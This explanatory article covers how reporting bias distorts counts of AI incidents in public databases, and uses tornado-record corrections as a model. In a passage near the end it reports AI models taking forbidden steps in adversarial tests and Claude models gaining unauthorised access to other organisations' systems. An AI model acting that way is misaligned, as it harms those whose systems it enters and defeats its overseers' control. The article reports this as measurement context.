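# Correcting for reporting bias when estimating AI incident frequency and severity

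## What does a count of AI incidents measure?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes, or allegedly contributes, to harm, such as when a robotaxi hits a cyclist, a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to extort money from her mother, or police arrest the wrong man because of a facial-recognition match. Several organisations keep public records of such events, and journalists and researchers cite the yearly totals as evidence of how fast AI harm is growing. Most entries come from news reports, so events that no journalist covered are usually missing, and nobody knows how many of those there are. This causes reporting bias, which means that the recorded events differ in number and kind from those that happened. Correcting for it involves asking how much of a rise in the count came from more harm rather than from more people looking for it.

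### The public records

Most of the annual charts draw on the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) presented it as a shared record for engineers, product managers and risk officers, modelled on aviation's accident files. Measuring how often failures occur was one of several intended uses. A report in the database is a single document, usually an article, and an incident groups all the reports on the same event. The Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, for example, were catalogued as incident 3, with 18 reports. Volunteers submit the reports, editors decide what qualifies, and near misses count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) drew on more than 750 incidents, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*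 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) put the total at 1,460 by spring 2026. On 21 September 2026 the newest incident on the AIID front page was number 1697, and a later page on the site, *Large language model developers*, includes number 1783. These serial numbers are only a rough guide to the database's size, but they put it well past 1,700 incidents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Its first phase began in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*. Software collects news stories from many countries, and language models sort them. The OECD uses "incident" only for events that led to harm and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring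 2026, a total of 14,530 entries. The OECD showed about 17,048 entries in mid-September, and its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 19,533 by 2 December, an increase of about 33 a day. That total is not a count of harms, since more than a third of the spring entries were hazards. The December entries include a British regulator's warning to banks about cryptography and a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a crash in asset prices.

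AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, grew out of a list kept by Charlie Pownall, who works in reputation management. It includes controversies as well as harmful events, so its scope is wider than the AIID's. McGregor thanked Pownall among the people whose submissions filled the AIID before its launch, so the two records have shared material from early on.

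The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies incidents from the AIID and adds none of its own. Its makers pass the AIID's reports to a language model, which sorts each incident by type of risk and cause and rates its severity, meaning how much harm it did. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* put the number of classified incidents at 1,600 in November 2026 and warned that voluntary reporting makes some sampling bias inevitable. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) mentions that the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used the classifications. Incidents that never reached the AIID's editors are missing from the tracker too, so a rise in both counts does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

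### The figures people quote

The best-known numbers appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It reports 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024; the yearly figure had stayed under 100 until 2022. It also reports that AIM's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. Our World in Data's chart *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) uses data from an earlier edition of the AI Index and covers 2012 to 2024.

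Both publications refer to "reported" incidents, but later accounts tend to weaken that qualifier. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cited the AIID's growth of 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024 as evidence that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. The article also quotes Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, who attributed part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. TechRound, a British business site, was less careful. It opened by saying that recorded harm had reached a new level, then treated the total as a sign of growing public exposure.

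TechRound's total for 2025 was 346, not 362, most likely because the two counts date from different days. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data both caution that editors keep adding incidents to past years. In September 2026, for example, the AIID added to its 2022 total the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used a licence-plate reader to stalk his wife. Local television had reported the case in October 2022.

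Counting incidents by the date they were added creates a different problem, because the count also changes with reporting effort, the work that journalists, submitters, editors, companies and software put into finding and recording incidents. By Atherton's tally, the AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July, an increase of 37 per cent. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, asked readers not to treat clusters in the later batch as measures of how often harm occurred. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people, because Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and then worked backwards through the local press. Those entries reflect a change in reporting effort and are not evidence that Kosovo suffers a tenth of the world's AI harm.

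The OECD labels AIM a "media discourse monitor" and notes on its page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, a point rarely mentioned alongside the rising curve. Neither trend measures how often harm occurs. The share would fall, for example, if newspapers ran more stories about AI company earnings. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also uses shares, sorting AIM's entries into 14 themes and finding that some gain coverage relative to others. Using shares removes the effect of growth in the total, but the results still depend on which subjects editors choose to cover.

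Incident counts also give every entry the same weight, however many people were affected. In September 2026 AIM had one entry for a Taiwanese gang that had used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, and in December it had one entry for faked photographs of two South Korean actors on a date. Mengesha and colleagues found the same problem in the AIID when they searched for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The 12 matching entries for 2025 describe between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, depending on how one reads the underlying reports. An incident count therefore measures how many stories editors or software have judged to be distinct, and gives very little information about how many people were harmed.

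### Three factors in one number

Even if everyone agreed on what one incident is, the count would still depend on several factors. Mengesha and colleagues name three: how widely people use AI, how often that use leads to harm, and how readily people observe and report incidents.

The amount of opportunity for harm is the exposure, in units that suit the system: miles driven, conversations held, people using a product. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Multiplying the two gives the number of harmful events one would expect to happen. Each of these has some chance of ending up in a given record, and that chance, averaged over all the events, is the reporting probability. It follows that

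expected recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

or, in symbols, E[C] = N × h × p. The word "expected" is there because chance moves the actual count around this value. How much? If incidents entered the record independently of one another, a yearly count of 233 would typically stray by about 15 in either direction, the square root of the count. Batches like the Kosovo one make the real scatter wider, but hardly wide enough to produce a jump of 129. Something did rise between 2024 and 2025, and the total can't tell us what.

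In a hypothetical example, a chatbot holds 10 million conversations in its first year, and 20 in every million cause harm. An incident database records one in ten of these harmful conversations, so it gains 20 incidents that year. The next year it gains 40.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if use doubled | Year 2, if harm per use doubled | Year 2, if reporting doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million | 10 million | 10 million |
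| Harmful events per million | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Harmful events that happened | 200 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The database looks the same in all three versions of year 2, but the right response to each is different. If use doubled, the chatbot is no more dangerous per conversation than before, but twice as many conversations end in harm. A regulator might limit who can use it or require the harm rate to fall as use grows, and crisis services would need to plan for more cases. If harm per use doubled, something has gone wrong with the system or with the way people use it, and the developer should find the cause and perhaps withdraw the latest version. If reporting doubled, harm did not increase, so the rise doesn't justify a new restriction, though the fuller record may well show that the old level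 of harm was worse than previously thought. Mengesha and colleagues similarly match growth in exposure with controls on deployment or access, and growth in the harm rate with work on whatever causes the harm.

A combination of these changes is more likely than any one alone. The count would also double if each of the three factors rose by 26 per cent. A flat count is not reassuring by itself, because harm per use could double while reporting halved, and the database would still record 20 incidents.

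The same arithmetic applies to growth. The AIID's count for 2025 was 1.55 times its count for 2024, and this ratio is the growth in exposure times the growth in the harm rate times the growth in the reporting probability. If the use of AI grew by more than 55 per cent and the reporting probability held steady, harm per use fell even though the incident total was a record. A constant reporting probability cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's, so the recorded trend matches the true trend even if nine in ten incidents go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to absolute numbers. But a change in the reporting probability distorts the trend, and there is every reason to expect such changes with AI.

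The formula works for only one kind of system at a time, because miles driven by a robotaxi can't be added to conversations with a chatbot. Reporting probabilities also vary enormously between kinds of harm. In an example from Mengesha and colleagues, a regulator investigates a fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle, but perhaps no one ever writes about a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. If AI use shifts towards applications whose harms are well covered, the total count rises even though reporting has not improved for any application. The formula also assumes one entry per incident. Where a record holds many duplicates, as AIM does, p becomes the average number of entries per incident and can exceed one.

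### Why tornadoes are a useful comparison

Meteorologists have faced a similar problem for much longer. For decades, a tornado entered the American records only if someone saw it or found the damage, so counts were low where few people lived and rose as settlement, spotters and radar spread. Tornado strength is also hard to establish. Instruments seldom measure the wind inside a tornado, so surveyors infer it from broken houses and trees, and a violent tornado over open fields may leave almost no evidence. The wind is the underlying hazard, meaning the strength of the dangerous thing itself rather than the damage it did (the OECD uses "AI hazard" in an unrelated sense). AI incidents likewise go unrecorded where nobody is watching, and people judge their seriousness by the harm they caused. The analogy fails in one way that matters for the statistics. A new town makes a tornado more likely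 to be reported but doesn't produce tornadoes, whereas a million new chatbot users bring both more witnesses and more opportunities for harm.

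## What makes the count change when harm does not?

Mengesha and colleagues list six filters that an event must pass to be counted in a database. A change in any of them changes the count. Someone must be able to detect the harm, and someone must recognise AI's part in it (attribution). A record of the event must exist and survive (recording), and it must reach a person who reports it (disclosure). A database must pick up the report (capture), and the event must fit that database's definition of an incident (scope). The reporting probability is the share of events that pass all six filters.

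### Six chances to lose an incident

Incident databases record some kinds of events almost every time. When a chatbot in the United States gives a shocking reply, users see the harm at once and know what produced it. The reply spreads on social media, the company issues a statement, and anyone who collects reports of AI incidents will come across the story.

The credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes is at the other extreme. A rejected applicant learns only that she didn't get the loan. She can't see the other rejections, so she has no reason to blame software rather than her own finances. The lender has the data but no incentive to publish it, and none of the people harmed can afford to sue. Eventually the lender replaces the model, and nobody has identified the problem.

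The scope filter can also exclude such cases. If a researcher later showed that the model had treated some postcodes worse than others, the finding would add to the incident count only if an editor could tie it to particular decisions or to an identifiable group of applicants. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to treat a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an "issue", which the AIID keeps separate from incidents.

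Mengesha and colleagues don't quantify the filters, so the table below uses invented pass rates. It starts with 2,000 events of each kind.

| Filter | Chatbot reply: pass rate | Events left | Credit scoring: pass rate | Events left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 1,900 | 40% | 800 |
| Attribution | 95% | 1,805 | 30% | 240 |
| Recording | 95% | 1,715 | 50% | 120 |
| Disclosure | 95% | 1,629 | 20% | 24 |
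| Capture | 90% | 1,466 | 25% | 6 |
| Scope | 95% | 1,393 | 50% | 3 |

Each rate applies only to the events that passed the earlier filters, so multiplying the rates gives the overall reporting probability, which is about 70 per cent for the chatbot replies and 0.15 per cent for the credit scores. Even the strictest credit-scoring filter lets one event in five through. Yet a reader of this database would conclude that shocking replies were more than 460 times as common as unfair credit scores, when the two were equally common. Mild losses also add up, so six filters that each pass 90 per cent of events together remove nearly half of them.

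The table also shows how much each count could grow without any change in harm. Perfect reporting would raise the number of chatbot entries by 44 per cent at most. The number of credit-scoring entries could rise more than 600-fold, and doubling the disclosure rate alone would take it from 3 to 6. A steep rise in recorded incidents is therefore weaker evidence of a real increase when the harm is hard to see than when it is conspicuous.

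Several filters are likely to loosen at once. After one well-publicised lawsuit over a credit model, other applicants have more reason to suspect software, lawyers to ask for records and reporters to follow up on complaints.

### How AIM and the AIID turn articles into entries

A news intelligence platform supplies AIM's software with clusters of articles about the same AI-related event. The software processes the news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat articles that appear more than four days apart as separate events. Serious cases are the most likely to split, because they keep making news. A death in March, a lawsuit in May and a settlement the following January could become three entries, two in one year's total and one in the next.

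The software also lets in articles that aren't about one specific event. Mengesha and colleagues found stories that combine several cases, explain a pattern or warn about a possible vulnerability. Such entries become more common when a subject becomes fashionable, whether or not anything new has happened.

The combined effect can be large. When Mengesha and colleagues repeated their search for chatbots and self-harm in AIM, they found eight matching American entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed the composite stories and merged the duplicates by hand, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, far too few to establish a trend. Chatbots and suicide may be an extreme example, since the subject has produced lawsuits and a great deal of commentary. Mengesha and colleagues still think that a database which overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower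 bound for most kinds of harm, because so many others go unreported. But a lower bound for each year doesn't establish the trend, because the amount of duplication can grow.

The AIID's total for a year can change when one volunteer takes a new job or sets up a keyword alert, because a few people submit most of the reports. By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Named contributors averaged 40 submissions each, but the distribution was very uneven. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. It found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. The most prolific were current or former editors. Most contributors read an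 article and send it in, though some use keyword alerts, systematic searches or machine translation.

In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attributed a 2022 dip in the AIID's intake of reports to a limitation in data collection rather than a fall in incidents. They were students writing for the database's blog, and they didn't explain the limitation. If they were right, growth rates that start from 2022, as several published ones do, start from an unusually low count. Editors have since been adding missed incidents, which partly corrects the undercount.

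Contributors' interests also affect the mix of incidents. Richards and colleagues counted seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspected sampling bias because a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. The number of reports attached to an incident, which ranged from 1 to 58, was a poor measure of press attention. One frequent submitter told them that the search for more articles ended when new ones stopped being interesting or time ran out.

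Once reports are submitted, the editors' rules determine how many incidents they count as. A later lawsuit or regulator's notice about the same event is added to the existing record, so a long court case doesn't inflate the AIID's count as it can inflate AIM's. But some events could be counted in more than one way. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* uses the scandal to illustrate the choice between recording one umbrella incident and recording a separate incident for each family. Either is defensible, and the choice could change the total by more than a year's worth of ordinary submissions.

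The counting rules also change. Version 2 of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, allows a campaign and a single event within it to each have their own incident, if both are useful to people searching the database. A propaganda operation that included one especially damaging fake video could then count twice. Atherton and McGregor forbid creating a separate incident for every post or target in a campaign, and they describe the rule as either new or a clarification, so it may have little effect. Anyone comparing 2026 with 2027 should still check whether it changed the counts. Atherton and McGregor also warn that totals for individual companies can change without any new incident when an editor merges two names for the same firm.

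### What journalists choose to cover

What both databases record depends on what the press chooses to cover. Richards and colleagues argue that incidents in the news tend to be surprising or controversial, and that coverage favours some harmed groups over others and misses harms that nobody has yet put into words. Only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media then reach the AIID, almost all of them through reports in English. Richards and colleagues draw the argument about surprise from earlier media research and did not measure the effect themselves. Because of this argument, they present their statistics as a description of the database, not of AI harm in general.

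Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured how coverage of AI risks differs between news outlets. They collected 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to pick out the articles that described harmful effects of AI and sort them by type of risk. Indian and Israeli outlets gave a substantially smaller share of their coverage to socioeconomic and environmental risks than outlets in the other four countries did. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks.

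Different harms could partly explain the differences between countries, but they are a weaker explanation for the differences between American outlets, which cover the same country and mostly the same AI products. The same incident probably has a different chance of coverage depending on who hears about it first. If outlets' preferences were fixed, they would not distort a trend, but they shift with elections, product launches and other news. A statistical correction for attention therefore needs to track interest in each subject, because interest in one kind of harm can fall while interest in AI as a whole rises.

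### When someone starts looking harder

Coverage usually changes gradually. A step change is a sudden shift in a series caused by a new rule, tool, definition or rating scale. The cause may be a new law or a new search tool, sometimes one that only a single organisation has adopted.

American figures on child sexual abuse material show how much one company's reports can change a count. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of child sexual exploitation from the public and from technology companies. It logged 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, which NCMEC says came from detecting suspected material in AI training datasets. Those reports gave investigators nothing to act on. Without them, the rise from 2024 to 2025 is about sixfold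 instead of 22-fold. The sixfold figure is rough because some of the 2024 reports may also be Amazon's. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying that it set up the reporting channel that year. If some of the 2024 reports were Amazon's, growth elsewhere was more than sixfold.

Amazon accounted for 380,000 of the nearly half a million reports in the first half of 2025, and many readers took the total as a count of abuse images made with AI. After a Bloomberg investigation, Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, explained that Amazon's reports were matches against a database of known images of real victims, and that none concerned AI-generated material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* traced the confusion to NCMEC's form, which had a single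 "Generative AI" checkbox. Amazon's reports fell under it only because the company found the images while building AI. Of the six filters, this example involves attribution, which here depended on how the form labeled the reports.

It's also unclear how much genuine material the scan found. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Amazon set its threshold low to avoid missing anything and so got a high percentage of false positives.

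The remaining 400,000 or so reports are also a mixture. According to NCMEC, more than 12,000 involved material that companies had found in training data, and over 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* adds that reports don't correspond to unique victims or images and that many don't establish what part AI played. These caveats don't rule out real growth. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. That count also depends on the IWF's own searching, but Amazon's scan can't explain the increase.

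Counts of software vulnerabilities are harder to interpret because analysts can't correct them by subtracting a single contributor. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A flaw may go unnoticed for years, so a better search raises the count even if programmers are no more careless than before. In a hypothetical case, AI searches double the number of flaws recorded in a year from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers exploit 1 per cent of the recorded flaws in both years.

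The steady percentage may sound reassuring, but it means that the number of exploited flaws doubles too, from 500 to 1,000. If the searches merely added flaws that no attacker cared about, the number exploited would stay at 500 and the share would drop to 0.5 per cent. A steady share could have several explanations:

- The newly found flaws may be as useful to attackers as the old ones.
- Publishing a flaw may show attackers where to aim before users have installed the fix.
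- Attackers may be using AI to exploit more flaws.
- Defenders may have become better at noticing attacks, which would be another reporting effect.

A doubling of exploited flaws does not necessarily mean twice the damage, because a flaw counts once whether criminals use it against one company or ten thousand. Attackers may also have been using some flaws before anyone recorded them, in which case the harm began before the entry. But recently recorded flaws have had little time to attract attackers, so the exploited share for the latest year may still rise.

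Searches inside AI companies can produce even larger numbers. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who said that the total included unsuccessful attempts, that some cases came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and that most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Some had real consequences; for instance, OpenAI's systems had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

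The sources also said that companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large count. In one set of adversarial tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model attempted something forbidden in 1.5 per cent of runs. At that rate, doubling the number of runs from one million to two million would raise the count from 15,000 episodes to 30,000 with no change in the model's behaviour. Mills gives no comparable figure from an earlier search, so we can't tell from the total whether such behaviour has become more common. Very few of the episodes would become AIID incidents, because the editors' guide normally excludes failures that stay inside testing.

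A wider search does not always find more incidents. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. A fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

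The wider search covered a lot of material where such access was unlikely, and a Claude model was judging the work of Claude models. But the search found all four known cases again, which is some evidence that it could recognise such cases. As a search widens, a count of rare and serious events may level off while a count of minor ones keeps rising.

### When a failure stops being news

Familiarity has the opposite effect on the count. If editors publish what is surprising, a failure becomes less likely to be reported as it becomes more common. The evidence for this in AI is weak. Chen and colleagues used software to group the AIID's reports by subject and found that robot accidents were among the most prominent topics between 2015 and 2018. Coverage of them then declined significantly, while coverage of self-driving cars kept growing. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in journalists'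 focus towards failures that affect more people. But they had no separate record of robot accidents for comparison, so robots may have hurt fewer people, or the AIID's contributors may have lost interest before the journalists did.

News outlets are also likely to report a shrinking share of court filings that contain citations invented by a chatbot. These filings are now so routine that the AIID's guide has a template title for them, with blanks for the law firm and the case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such filings double every year, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, while the share that reaches the news falls from 60 per cent to 40, 15 and 5. The database would record 60, 80, 60 and 40 cases. An analyst would conclude that the problem peaked in the second year and then declined, although it had grown eightfold. A database that covered many kinds of failure would show a series of these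 rises and falls, each starting when a kind of failure was new.

The AIID has some protection against this because it accepts court documents as well as articles, and its volunteers can keep submitting cases that newspapers ignore. But volunteers get bored too, and the editors' rules can have a similar effect. When the same system fails again for similar reasons and does similar harm, an editor may file the new event as a "variant" of a known incident instead of opening a new one. This keeps the database readable, but repeated failures add less to the count than new kinds of failure do.

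News fatigue could also distort recorded severity. Reporters who no longer cover routine failures will probably still cover fatal ones, so the average recorded incident would become more severe even if the mix of actual incidents stayed the same.

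## How do meteorologists tell more tornadoes from better reporting?

Americans reported about 600 tornadoes a year in the 1950s and about 1,200 a year in the early 2000s. Verbout, Brooks and colleagues (2006), in *Evolution of the U.S. Tornado Database*, thought it unlikely that the weather alone had caused the doubling. Nearly all the extra reports were of weak tornadoes, which people miss most often.

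### How a tornado enters the record

Each local office of the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, documents the tornadoes in its own group of counties. Staff log preliminary reports as they arrive, often from people watching the storm, and then survey the damage. They may confirm a tornado, decide that ordinary wind was responsible, or merge two reports of the same event. The Storm Prediction Center, a national forecasting office, later joins the county records into one track per tornado. *Errors, Oddities and Artifacts in U.S. Tornado Data, 1995–2021* (Edwards, Elliott and colleagues) found that preliminary reports since 2006 had exceeded the final count by an average of 308 a year. AI incident totals tend to start too low instead, because editors keep adding cases to past years.

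Surveyors also rate each tornado from 0 to 5 by the worst damage it did. They used the Fujita (F) scale until 2007 and have used the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale since. Here, F0 means the weakest class on either scale, and F1+ means all stronger classes.

What counts as one tornado has changed too. Older entries often describe a single tornado that "skipped" along, lifting off the ground and touching down again. McCarthy and Schaefer note in *Tornado Trends Over the Past Thirty Years* that surveyors now usually record a series of separate tornadoes, so the same storm would add more to a modern total.

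### Where the extra reports came from

In *Tornadoes and Climate Change* (2014), Harold Brooks of the government's National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) put the number of F0 tornadoes at fewer than 100 a year in the 1950s and 700 to 800 sixty years later, while F1+ tornadoes stayed near 500 a year. Brooks and Doswell (2001), in *Some aspects of the international climatology of tornadoes by damage classification*, counted seven F0 reports a year in the 1920s and about 700 in the 1990s.

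The largest jump between any two decades came when a government agency took over collecting reports in the early 1950s. Reports of F0 to F2 tornadoes rose from about 150 a year in the 1940s to 450 in the 1950s. Another increase followed in the early 1980s, when the Weather Service began checking whether its tornado warnings were correct, which gave local offices a reason to look for damage they might otherwise have ignored. In the early and mid-1990s, the Weather Service installed a national network of Doppler radars. These measure how fast rain and debris are moving towards or away from the radar, so forecasters can see rotation inside a storm and know where to send a survey team.

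The number of potential witnesses also grew. Towns spread, local offices trained networks of storm spotters, and mobile phones and video cameras made it easier to report a tornado and provide evidence of it. Elish (2013), in *Researchers develop model to correct tornado records*, also attributes many more reports from the rural Plains to storm chasing, a hobby that became popular after the 1996 film *Twister*.

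Reports rose more suddenly in South Africa. The Eastern Cape province recorded five tornadoes between 1905 and 1995. After two well-publicised tornadoes elsewhere in the country in the summer of 1998–99, it recorded ten in the rest of that season. Brooks and Doswell concluded that the earlier total was probably too low.

More reports also bring more mistakes. McCarthy and Schaefer recall Illinois research that concluded that only half of all tornadoes were reported, and that half of the reports weren't of tornadoes. They suspect that straight-line winds caused some of the damage recorded as F0.

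Even so, part of the increase could be real, and meteorologists have several simple ways to check. The AI version of each check below is a proposal by analogy, not a published result.

### Following only the tornadoes too strong to miss

A tornado that flattens part of a town will be recorded even if no one was chasing it. If most strong tornadoes were already reported in the 1950s, reporting could not have improved much since, and any trend in their number should come mostly from the weather. NOAA's fact sheet *Tornadoes, Climate Variability, and Climate Change* (2023) applies this check by leaving out F0 tornadoes, the weakest category, and the upward trend in the annual count nearly disappears.

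Surveyors tend to underrate powerful tornadoes over open country because they find little damage there. Potvin, Broyles and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency*, estimated that the central United States had about three times as many tornadoes capable of F2+ damage between 1975 and 2018 as the record contains. People would probably notice such a tornado, but surveyors could still rate it F0 or F1. As houses spread into the countryside, surveyors rate more of these tornadoes correctly, so the count of strong tornadoes can rise with no change in the weather.

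Changes in rating practice have also affected the counts. Verbout and colleagues found that F2+ tornadoes declined after the 1950s, and they suspect that early ratings were too high. The F1+ series avoids that problem, but its count rose after the rating scale changed in 2007. *Changes in Tornado Climatology Accompanying the Enhanced Fujita Scale* (Edwards, Brooks and Cohn, 2021) compares the 12 years before the change with the 12 years after it. The total hardly moved, from 14,734 tornadoes to 14,602, but the number in class 0 fell from 9,358 to 8,018 and the number in class 1 rose from 3,809 to 4,791. The F1+ classes together grew by 22 per cent.

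The result changes again at a higher threshold. Pielke (2026), in *Tornado Damage and Frequency*, reports that F3+ tornadoes fell from 49 a year in 1975–1984 to 26 a year in 2015–2024, though he cautions that stricter ratings may explain some of the decline. Anyone using this check has to know how the ratings were made before choosing a threshold.

For AI, the obvious counterpart is to track only deaths. This should work fairly well for driverless cars, because police investigate fatal crashes and can establish whether a person or the software was driving. It would work much less well for suicides linked to chatbots. The authorities record the death, but the chatbot's role comes to light only if a relative reads the conversations and thinks they mattered. Relatives have had more reason to look since the first lawsuits, so even deaths have probably become more likely to be reported as AI incidents.

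Deaths are also rare, which makes trends hard to see, and a steady death count would not show whether nonfatal harms, such as unfair credit scores, had changed.

### Counting days instead of tornadoes

Meteorologists can reduce the effect of better reporting by counting tornado days, which are days with at least one tornado. If spotters find twelve tornadoes in an afternoon where their predecessors would have found eight, the annual tornado count rises by four but the number of tornado days stays the same. McCarthy and Schaefer, who credit the climatologist Stanley Changnon with promoting this measure, found between 151 and 211 tornado days a year from 1970 to 2002. The number of tornado days did not grow as rapidly as the number of reports.

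How well this works depends on how many tornadoes occur together. Suppose *k* tornadoes strike on one day and each has an independent probability *p* of being recorded. The day counts as a tornado day if at least one is recorded, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table shows what happens if *p* rises from 50 to 80 per cent, which would raise the count of individual tornadoes by 60 per cent.

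| Tornadoes that day | Chance the day counts, p = 50% | Chance the day counts, p = 80% | Spurious increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 99.2% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

Counting days removes nearly all the reporting bias from busy days and none of it from days with a single tornado.

*Increased variability of tornado occurrence in the United States* (Brooks, Carbin and Marsh, 2014) combined two checks by counting days with tornadoes instead of individual tornadoes and leaving out those rated below F1. According to Climate Central's *Tornado Days Decreasing, but Number Per Day Rising* (2014), days with at least one F1+ tornado fell from about 150 a year to 100, while days with 30 or more rose from typically no more than one a year in the 1960s and 1970s to about three. In 1973, there were 187 tornado days, and two had 30 or more tornadoes. In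 2011, there were only 110 tornado days, but nine had 30 or more.

Better reporting should have pushed both figures up. Brooks found it very difficult to imagine how changes in reporting could produce opposite trends, since one would require more aggressive data collection and the other more conservative. This argument is good but not conclusive, because both changes could have happened. Better detection might have added tornadoes to the busy days while stricter surveys moved lone, borderline cases from F1 to F0. Verbout and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, since the overrating they found was mostly at F2 and above. NOAA also questions the trends because they coincide with the arrival of the Doppler radars and neither is statistically significant for 1992–2022.

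AI incidents are too frequent for simply counting the days with at least one incident to work. AIM gains about 33 entries a day, so practically every day would count. The AIID is smaller but has the same problem. If its 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025 had fallen on random dates, they would have occupied about 172 and 230 days, an increase of 33 per cent instead of 55. The lower figure is not corrected for reporting bias. Incidents share more dates as they become more numerous, so counting days would shrink the measured increase even if all of the growth were real.

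It would make more sense to group incidents by shared cause. An analyst could count the product versions with at least one recorded incident in each quarter, so that a faulty release would count once however many users complained or newspapers reported it. But harms that surface one at a time would still be missed if a single report were missing, like days with only one tornado. A biased credit model can also run for years, so it is hard to assign the harm to one quarter.

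### Removing a fitted reporting trend

Forecasters often want to know whether a year is unusually active by modern standards, so they need to make old and new tornado counts comparable. Verbout and colleagues fitted a straight line to the annual totals for 1954 to 2003 and found an increase of about 14 reports a year. They used the line as the expected count for each year and compared the actual count with it. For example, a day needed six reports in 1954 to reach 1 per cent of the year's expected count, and 13 in 2003.

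The Storm Prediction Center's *Inflation Adjusted Annual Tornado Running Total* uses the same idea to restate past years at the 2007 level of reporting:

adjusted count = observed count − fitted value for that year + fitted value for 2007

The fitted value for 2007 is 1,283.3, so a year in any decade that was 100 below its own fitted value gets an adjusted count of 1,183.3. The centre then multiplies each year's daily running totals by a single factor so that they end at the adjusted annual count. It acknowledges that multiplying can't restore a tornado to a day with no reports, because any multiple of zero is zero.

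Adding a fixed number also makes the early years look less variable than they were. If the expected count was 550 and people reported 650 tornadoes, the year was 18 per cent busier than normal. After the adjustment it appears only 8 per cent busier, because the expected count rises to 1,283 while the excess stays at 100. Multiplying the observed count by the ratio of the two fitted values would preserve the 18 per cent.

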